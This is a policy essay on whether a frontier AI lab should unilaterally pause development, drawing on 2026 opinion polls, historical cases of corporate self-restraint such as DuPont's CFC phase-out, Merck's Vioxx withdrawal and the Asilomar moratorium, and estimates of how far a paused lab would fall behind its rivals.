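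Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) records a clear rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good, but only back to about its 2023 level of 40%. The change was largest among adults under 30, and the share of that group who expected AI to reduce jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%. Worry about jobs therefore explains the rise at least as well as fear of catastrophe does. The fourth question shows that the same worry was growing well before the warnings of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's trend figures date the later result to a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. More people had also tried AI by then. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used it to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026.

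Comparing different pollsters' results can be misleading. From May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a polling center. The two pollsters recruit respondents differently, and 8% of AP-NORC's chose "too slowly", compared with 2% of YouGov's, so the lower figure in September is not good evidence that the summer's accidents and warnings reassured people. The May result does show that most Americans wanted AI to slow down before the July attack or Amodei's essay. Even before Mythos, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults and found that 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned.

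As early as April 2023, about 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favored temporarily pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Given several options for the pace of AI, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published in the week after Amodei's essay, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

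Most people already favored the rules a pausing lab would be asking for, which helps the lab but leaves a pause with less to achieve. Congress still hadn't acted, and one reason may be that few people vote on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, about 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. A halt by a famous company might do more to make AI a priority for voters than to change what they think of it.

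A lab that paused would start with very little public trust. After the chief executives had spent September calling for caution, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so a party could still claim the issue as its own.

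### Separating a warning from everything around it

New AI abilities and real accidents accompanied the warnings of 2026 and often prompted them. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what the model could do, lab employees published their letter a week after an attack, and Amodei gave that attack as one of his reasons for writing. Even if every poll had jumped in September, nobody could have said how much of the jump came from the warnings, or how much of the warnings' effect came from their being costly.

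The causes may also strengthen one another's effects. Suppose a pause alone would raise public concern by two percentage points and an accident alone by four, but both together would raise it by 12, because the accident makes the lab's fears believable. The pause then adds two points if it is counted before the accident and eight if it is counted after. Eight is the right figure for a lab deciding whether to pause just after an accident.

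A few comparisons can still help show whether a costly warning had an effect. One is between Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced similar restrictions on GPT-5.6 without having made the same sacrifice. Another is between different fears about AI. If a warning about losing control of AI moves opinion, fear of extinction should rise more than fear of unemployment, which the warning didn't mention. If both rise equally, people are probably reacting to AI in general.

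Researchers can also estimate a warning's effect if a survey happens to be under way when the news breaks. People interviewed on the Friday before Amodei's essay should differ very little from those interviewed on the Sunday after it, provided the pollster reached them in random order. With about 2,400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of four percentage points. They would still have to check that no other event that Saturday caused the change, and that it lasted more than a week.

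A December poll could not isolate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, because Anthropic announced the delay on the same day as its results on encryption, and a government warning about the security of current cryptography followed two days later. The delay should otherwise have been the best test so far, since the company said that no incident had prompted it.

Unlike a researcher, a lab that wanted its halt to be persuasive would want it to coincide with other evidence of danger, as long as that evidence came from outside the lab. If the lab stopped after a rival's accident, the public would have a fresh reason to believe in the danger. The halt would also be harder to dismiss as a response to pressure, because the lab would face much less pressure than after an accident of its own.

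## When corporate self-restraint led to rules for a whole industry

Companies in older industries have sometimes given up products before any law required it. In three well-known cases, DuPont phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, Merck withdrew a painkiller, and technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police. In a fourth case, biologists stopped some of their own experiments. Wider rules followed in three of these four cases, but the restraint was the main reason for them in only one.

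### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The next year DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. DuPont itself judged what counted as reputable, and it kept making CFCs for well over a decade.

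Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its spray cans, was the first company to stop using them. It announced the phase-out in 1975, and other large consumer companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, write that this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out all nonessential CFC sprays. Supporters of a unilateral AI pause hope for a similar sequence, but Johnson Wax gave up little because pump sprays were a cheap alternative. Politicians were also already acting, and Oregon had passed its own ban. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market.

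DuPont changed its position in September 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger, but it called limits on worldwide emissions prudent and supported a treaty because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It didn't offer to cut its own production first. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

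DuPont's own halt came last. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It set no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, though a spokeswoman expected most CFCs to be gone by the end of the century.

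The phase-out therefore can't have caused the treaty, but DuPont's earlier support probably helped. Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united opposition to international limits. Luck mattered too. President Reagan overruled his own administration to approve the treaty, and Britain, the treaty's most prominent European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community during the negotiations.

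DuPont's phase-out is more likely to have influenced the next agreement, in 1990, when governments strengthened the protocol to end CFC production by 2000. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had called the company's announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon. The scientific panel had already supplied the evidence of danger, and DuPont added evidence that the world could manage without CFCs.

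### Whether DuPont gave anything up

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the treaty served DuPont's interests. CFCs had become a poor business, with prices that had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs.

A company might ask for a rule that binds everyone but refuse to move first. Suppose, using invented figures, that DuPont sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at a profit of $50 a tonne, or $5,000 in all. If it stops alone, its customers go to a competitor and it earns nothing. If a treaty stops everyone and DuPont then sells 40 tonnes of a substitute at a profit of $1,000 a tonne, it earns $40,000.

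On this account, a company that cared nothing about ozone would also have supported the treaty, so DuPont's support was weak evidence that it saw a danger. Its European competitors also discounted its support, suspecting that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, said that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont's managers told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them.

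Other evidence suggests that the substitutes were far from ready. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Before 1987 these patents were few and their number wasn't growing. They then rose by about 400% relative to patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by about 135% according to a second statistical method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was signed, patents should have jumped at once and then fallen back, but they rose gradually over several years.

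DuPont also took a risk. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that substitutes for the most important uses were at least five years away, and that one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Falkner reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million looking for substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

The two accounts are fairly compatible. Chemists knew which molecules to try, but nobody had a reason to pay to make them safe and cheap until a treaty guaranteed a market. DuPont expected to win the competition that followed. It gave up a declining product for a good chance at a better one. A frontier lab would sacrifice much more by abandoning its most valuable work.

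DuPont didn't get the rules it wanted, which included a transition of 20 to 30 years. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made from scarce CFCs, and in 1990 it scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies, some of DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. This bears on the charge that a lab calls for regulation to protect its own business, since even a company with DuPont's influence lost control of the rules it had helped to start.

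### Merck and the drug-safety law of 2007

Merck made a larger sacrifice. On September 30, 2004, it withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that 20 million people had taken and that brought in $2.5 billion a year, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005). A trial that Merck had commissioned had shown that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of a heart attack or stroke. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't ordered the withdrawal. Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

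Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx was strong evidence that the drug was dangerous, because the company with the most to lose had acted on its own data. It was weaker evidence of Merck's good character, since even a careless company would probably have stopped selling the drug after such a result to avoid ruinous lawsuits. Earlier studies had also pointed to heart problems, and the FDA had responded in 2002 only by adding a precaution to the label, according to Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx*.

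The Senate Finance Committee held a hearing within weeks. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the senators that the agency's drug reviews were widely recognized as a "gold standard" (Kweder's prepared testimony). David Graham, a safety reviewer at the agency, contradicted her. He estimated that Vioxx might have killed as many as 55,000 Americans and said the FDA was incapable of protecting the country from another such drug.

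Congress took almost three years to pass the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law let the FDA order label changes and require safety studies of drugs already on sale, as the Center for Public Integrity describes. According to DMI Blog (2007), the law was partly a response to concern about drugs like Vioxx, and it passed the House 405 to 7 and the Senate unanimously. The new powers covered every drug company, so one company's decision did lead to rules for the whole industry.

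But the harm probably influenced Congress far more than Merck's restraint did. Merck got little credit for the withdrawal, and the hearings were about why it hadn't come sooner. Congress also had to pass a bill renewing the fees that drug companies pay to fund the FDA's reviews, which were about to expire, and it could attach the safety provisions to that bill. A lab that pauses can't count on a similar bill being available.

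### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the software. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition system for a year, and Microsoft followed the next day.

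Companies copied a competitor's halt faster here than in the other three cases. All three gave up little, because police contracts were a minor part of their business. Their halts differed in strength. Microsoft promised to stay out until a national law was in place, according to Smart Cities Dive, while Amazon set an end date and kept supplying groups that search for missing children. IBM's decision followed more than two years of criticism over accuracy, racial profiling and mass surveillance, a person familiar with it said in The Nation (Thailand)'s *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020).

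All three companies wanted the government to act. Amazon hoped that its one-year halt "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Congress passed no such rules that year, and Amazon extended its halt indefinitely. Members of Congress were still trying to pass rules in September 2026. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new version of a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress before using biometric surveillance systems.

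The states did more. Fifteen have limited or banned some police uses of facial recognition, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*. The companies' halts may have encouraged some of these laws, but the movement was already under way. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology a year before IBM acted.

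Meanwhile, police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had no consumer brand to protect. Federal use has also grown. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Illinois and Chicago say in a January 2026 lawsuit that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a face-scanning app more than 100,000 times in the field. The agency had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. This outcome fits the replaceability argument well, since the careful companies left and their customers found other suppliers.

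### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

In 1974, scientists, most of them at universities, stopped some of their work with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different species and growing it in bacteria. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting genes from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria.

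Nobody had been hurt, but there was a fear that altered bacteria might escape and infect people. The letter acknowledged that this risk was only potential. Berg had already postponed an experiment of this kind after another scientist raised the danger. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

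As far as historians know, researchers kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments. Some experiments would have to use bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the same approach.

Here the restraint largely caused the rules. The scientists who held back had asked for rules, no accident had happened that could explain them instead, and the NIH used much of the scheme the scientists had designed. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Private companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people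 had feared.

The scientists gave up much less than a frontier lab would by pausing. The moratorium lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and cost nobody any sales. Researchers who obeyed it risked losing a discovery to a competitor, but the competitor would have had trouble publishing the result or getting another grant. A frontier lab's rivals would face no similar penalty for continuing their work during its pause.

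| Restraint | What they gave up | Evidence of harm then | Rules that followed | Did restraint cause them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1986–88 | A declining product, with no fixed date | Strong by March 1988 | 1987 treaty, then a full phase-out agreed in 1990 | Partly |
| Merck, 2004 | $2.5 billion a year in sales | A large clinical trial | 2007 drug-safety law | Slightly; the harm mattered more |
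| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Small sales to police | Research on errors and bias | Some state laws, no federal one | Not at the federal level |
| Biologists, 1974 | About seven months of some experiments | None, only a plausible risk | 1976 guidelines for NIH-funded institutions | Largely |

The size of the sacrifice doesn't predict the result. The biologists lost the least money and had the most direct influence on the rules, while Merck lost the most and had its influence mainly through a scandal that Congress could investigate. This is a problem for the signalling argument, according to which a more expensive act should be more persuasive.

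### When voluntary action weakens demand for a law

Restraint can also make regulation less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argue that companies can head off stricter government limits by adopting modest ones themselves. They tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, who all press for environmental rules.

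In the experiments, relatively modest voluntary steps by companies to protect the environment made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

That result is bad news for voluntary agreements such as the White House accord, because modest measures with wide participation weakened demand for laws the most. A full halt by one lab would be neither modest nor industry-wide, so it should weaken that demand less. It could still weaken demand if several rivals responded with smaller gestures and the public concluded that the industry was dealing with the problem.

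Suppose 70% of people would support a law that limits every lab. One lab's pause persuades a third of the remaining 30%, which adds 10 points, but it also convinces one in ten of the original supporters that the companies can handle it, which removes seven. Support rises to 73%. If three more labs then announce short delays, and the share of original supporters who think the companies can handle it rises to one in five, support falls to 66%. With these invented numbers, the pause builds more support for the law when rivals visibly refuse to join than when they announce short delays.

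*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. When there is no active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, and activists gain. When the regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to forestall its rules, and they gain at the activists' expense. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

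Little other research has examined this effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) note that scholars had generally not asked whether companies' voluntary efforts change what voters want from the government, with Malhotra and colleagues a notable exception. The six issues Malhotra and colleagues studied were environmental, and people may react differently to a company that says its own product could kill them. The solar-panel experiments showed that people also respond well to advocates who follow their own advice, so a pause could have both effects at once.

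DuPont guarded against this in its 1986 statement by arguing that only joint action by governments would work. A pausing lab could do the same and name the law it wants, which would make it harder for politicians to offer a voluntary pact instead.

### What separates the cases

Five conditions help explain why restraint spread in some cases and not in others. The last column gives a rough judgement for AI in late 2026.

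| Condition | CFCs | Vioxx | Facial recognition | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, of errors and bias | No | Partly |
| A ready substitute | Partly | Yes, other painkillers | Yes, other police methods | Yes, safer versions of the experiments | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Few laboratories | Yes, at the frontier |
| A regulator with powers | Yes | Yes, but limited | No | Yes, through funding | Barely |
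| Restrained party asked for rules on itself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Already having a regulator seems to matter most. Wherever national or international rules followed, an agency was already responsible for the subject. The EPA had proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, the FDA licensed drugs, and the NIH could withhold funding. After Vioxx, the FDA could make some of the proposed changes without waiting for Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* explains. Congress would have had to create rules for facial recognition from nothing, and it never did.

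AI is closer to facial recognition in that no American agency has clear authority to stop a company from training a more capable model, although the Commerce Department's export powers let it limit who uses one. A lab that paused now would be asking Congress to create that authority and use it.

This suggests that a halt may be more useful for tightening an existing rule than for creating one. DuPont's phase-out came when a treaty already existed, so governments had a meeting at which they could change its targets. Dugoua argues that the modest first targets pushed companies to innovate, which made the stricter targets of 1990 easier to accept. An AI law that began with testing and embedded evaluators might similarly produce the tools for verifying a slowdown, and a lab's halt could then persuade legislators to add limits on training.

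AI looks more like CFCs in its number of producers. Maxwell and Briscoe counted fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers, and the United States has about as many frontier labs. Chinese developers complicate the comparison. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive. An AI treaty would need a comparable threat, perhaps restrictions on advanced chips, which Washington already uses to compete with China.

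The evidence on AI is real but harder for outsiders to check than the evidence on CFCs was. Scientists with no stake in CFCs could measure ozone from the ground and from aircraft. Much of what AI labs know about their models stays inside the labs, and embedded evaluators have only begun to change that. The recombinant DNA case shows that people can agree to rules without proof of harm, but those rules required little of them, and most could expect to resume work soon.

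The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. Refrigerator makers only needed something that cooled as well. Customers who want a more capable AI model can't get that from a safer product, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. A lab that pauses can keep selling its existing models, but it has nothing new to sell when the law stops its rivals. The nearest equivalent would be a safety technique that the law required and the lab had already mastered. Regulation would then be profitable for the lab, which would make its motives easier to doubt, as happened to DuPont.

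AI labs only partly meet the last condition, because they ask for binding rules but not always strict ones, as Anthropic's October draft showed. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) shows that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products and get them by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. A request for rules is therefore more convincing when the regulator can gather its own evidence.

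Four cases can't establish which of these conditions is necessary. CFCs and facial recognition differ in several ways, so either the number of suppliers or the lack of a regulator could explain the different outcomes. People also remember the ozone treaty and Asilomar because they worked. Suppose companies restrained themselves 100 times and rules followed in 10 cases. If historians wrote about all 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures, restraint would appear to work about half the time (10 of 19 cases), when the true rate was one in ten.

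## Whether a lab that leaves the frontier keeps its influence on policy

DuPont had other chemicals to sell after it gave up CFCs, and Merck had other drugs after it withdrew Vioxx, so governments still had to deal with both companies. A frontier lab that halts training has only its existing models, which fall further behind every month. If its influence declines as they do, it may have little left by the time a government is ready to write rules. Congress took almost three years to pass a drug safety law after the Vioxx withdrawal.

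*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the company's approach is deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence". A pause would threaten some parts of that influence much sooner than others.

### Five sources of influence

A paused lab's unpublished knowledge of the newest models would lose value faster than its other sources of influence. Officials listen to Anthropic partly because its staff have worked with models nobody outside the company has seen. Once rivals had released two or three better models, a paused lab would know less about the frontier than its rivals' customers. It would still know what fault had made it stop, and that knowledge would matter for as long as newer models had the same fault.

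Governments would keep using the lab's products for some time, since agencies need time to test and approve a replacement. But the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies about two months after it broke with Anthropic. The influence a lab gets from government use of its products has no obvious way to grow during a pause.

Leaving the frontier would hardly affect a lab's lobbying budget. Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. At that rate, 0.1% of the money from its share sale would fund more than 11 years of lobbying. A lab that paused might also lobby more effectively, because it would have no new model of its own to protect.

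Expert staff could start leaving within weeks of a halt, though it might also attract people who had refused to work for a company in the AI race. Public standing is the source of influence most likely to grow, since people find advocates who follow their own advice more credible. That gain could fade within a year or two if the lab dropped out of the news.

### How far behind a pause would leave the lab

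*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model has reached a given length when it completes tasks of that length half the time. The best public models have reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If rivals keep up this pace for *t* months, the length of task their models can complete will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

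| Length of pause | Rivals multiply their task length by | Rivals' task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| One year | 10 | 272 hours |

These figures assume that the labs start level, that the paused lab makes no progress during the pause, and that it advances no faster than the others afterward. Under the last assumption, a lab that paused for six months stays six months behind, and its rivals' models always handle tasks 3.2 times as long as its own can.

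In practice a paused lab might do better. Anthropic's six-week delay covered only pretraining, so its models could still improve in other ways, and a lab that restarts can copy what worked for its rivals. It might also do worse, because it would restart with weaker AI tools for building its next model, and its rivals could speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from METR's report on Anthropic that no visible bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. If the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete fell to 1.8 months, that length would grow about tenfold at rival labs during a six-month pause.

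A lab with a three-month lead would still be about six weeks ahead after a six-week pause, but three months behind after a six-month pause. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most wants to pause, so a six-week pause would eliminate that lead.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error would put the six-month figure between about 2.9 and 3.6.

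A multiple of 3.2 is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also describes work that a computer can check, such as coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government would want a paused lab's help with designing evaluations, and the lab's staff could keep providing it while rivals' models pulled far ahead at coding.

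### Who gets a hearing

Five frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September, but no evaluator, university or campaign group did. Amodei was evidently included among the signatories because he runs a frontier lab, even though Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman". A government that wants AI companies to police themselves needs the signatures of labs still building much more than that of a lab that has stopped.

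Access to policymakers didn't get Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the limits on the pace of AI development that he wanted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, reported in July that the company was isolated in nearly every argument over AI policy while it was the most valuable startup in the world. A lab that left the frontier would lose access, but Anthropic's access hasn't yet won it many allies.

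Congress has been more receptive. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the October draft bill went to a small number of congressional offices already working on these issues. He added that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be written into legislation. A paused lab could still employ the lawyers and engineers that this work requires.

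*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment on whether money buys this kind of access. The researchers worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. According to the researchers' summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the donors weren't rich or famous, and none of them mentioned huge gifts.

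The experiment measured meetings, not votes, and a later test that sent public-records requests to American municipalities failed to find a similar advantage. Still, it suggests that a paused lab could get meetings with quite modest spending. Winning an argument against its rivals would be much harder:

- Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter alone, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That is more than Anthropic spent in the whole first half of the year.
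- OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).
- AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, by the count in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

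Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. But if Steinhauser is roughly right, a rich lab that had stopped training and lobbied for strict limits would stand out.

### Influence without a frontier model

Some of the best-known experts on AI risk don't sell AI models. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize the year after he left Google. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by about 30 countries. Their authority comes from decades of research, so it lasts longer than a lab's technical lead, which a competitor could overtake in six months. Even so, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill they both supported.

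METR is a closer model for a lab, because its influence comes from current technical work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that people who welcome rapid progress and people who fear a catastrophe both cite METR's chart of task lengths, and that some chief executives have changed strategy in light of such forecasts. METR has become influential enough that people read more into its work than it contains; the article notes that the chart measures neither how many jobs AI could replace nor the chance of an AI takeover.

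METR can study the newest models only because several companies give it access. A paused lab would find it hard to get the same access, because rivals would be far more reluctant to show their models to a company that might start competing with them again in three months. They might trust a lab that had left for good, so an indefinite exit could eventually lead to a role like METR's, which a short pause rules out.

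### Staff and safety research

The people most likely to leave are those who train new models, since they would have the least to do and the most offers from rivals. Others would leave because their shares had lost value, or because they believed somebody careful had to keep working at the frontier. The fictional news report of April 2026 includes an engineer who can't bear to sit idle while others develop the technology, and another employee who turned down other jobs and moved for a role that no longer exists. Safety researchers have more reason to stay, but some need the newest models for their work.

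These departures would help rivals, though safety research might still grow. Suppose a lab has 800 researchers working on capabilities and 200 on safety. If 400 of the capabilities researchers leave and half of them join rivals, the rivals gain 200 experienced people. If the lab moves the 400 who stay to safety work, its safety team triples to 600. The larger team would be less experienced and would need enough computing power for everyone.

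Whether the lab could pay for safety research during a halt depends mostly on how fast customers left. If Anthropic's sales halved every six months, they would fall from about $81 billion a year to $20 billion after one year and $5 billion after two. The company could probably afford experiments on its existing models for the first year. After that, safety research would compete for money with the computing power the company had already agreed to buy.

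A paused lab's safety research would also need to stay relevant. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them, and a paused lab could keep publishing. But a technique that controls a model capable of 27-hour tasks may fail on one capable of 272-hour tasks, and the paused lab couldn't test it on the stronger model. It would need a rival, or a government with access to rivals' models, to run the test.

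### A short pause and an indefinite exit

A lab that pauses for three months from a leading position keeps most of its staff, its government customers and its understanding of the frontier. The June proposal for such a pause, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, notes that after Anthropic withheld Mythos, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, called for a German AI safety institute. The proposal argues that withholding the model probably caused more of a stir than its hacking abilities alone would have. That is hard to establish, but only a lab with a frontier model can withhold one, and a lab still at the frontier after its pause can do so again with its next model.

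An indefinite exit is a stronger signal than a temporary pause because the lab gives up more, including much of what makes officials want to hear from it. Suppose 30% of the relevant officials believe a lab is sincere about the danger, and 90% would consult it on a new law. If belief and willingness to consult are independent, 27% both believe the lab and would consult it. Suppose that three months into a halt, 60% believe it and 80% would consult it, so the combined share rises to 48%. If after a year 80% believe it but only 30% would consult it, the share falls to 24%, slightly below where it started.

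With these invented figures, the lab is most influential a few months after it pauses. A lab that expected this would have its draft law, evidence and outside evaluators ready on the first day of the pause. It could also lend researchers to government agencies, where their advice would still count after the lab's standing declined.

A lab could also slow down without stopping. Mowshowitz argues that a company can set an example from second place. His argument applies to policy as well, since xAI signed the accord on the same terms as OpenAI while leasing computing power to its competitors. A lab that deliberately stayed a few months behind the leader would send a weaker signal than one that halted, but could keep sending it for the years that a law or treaty might take.
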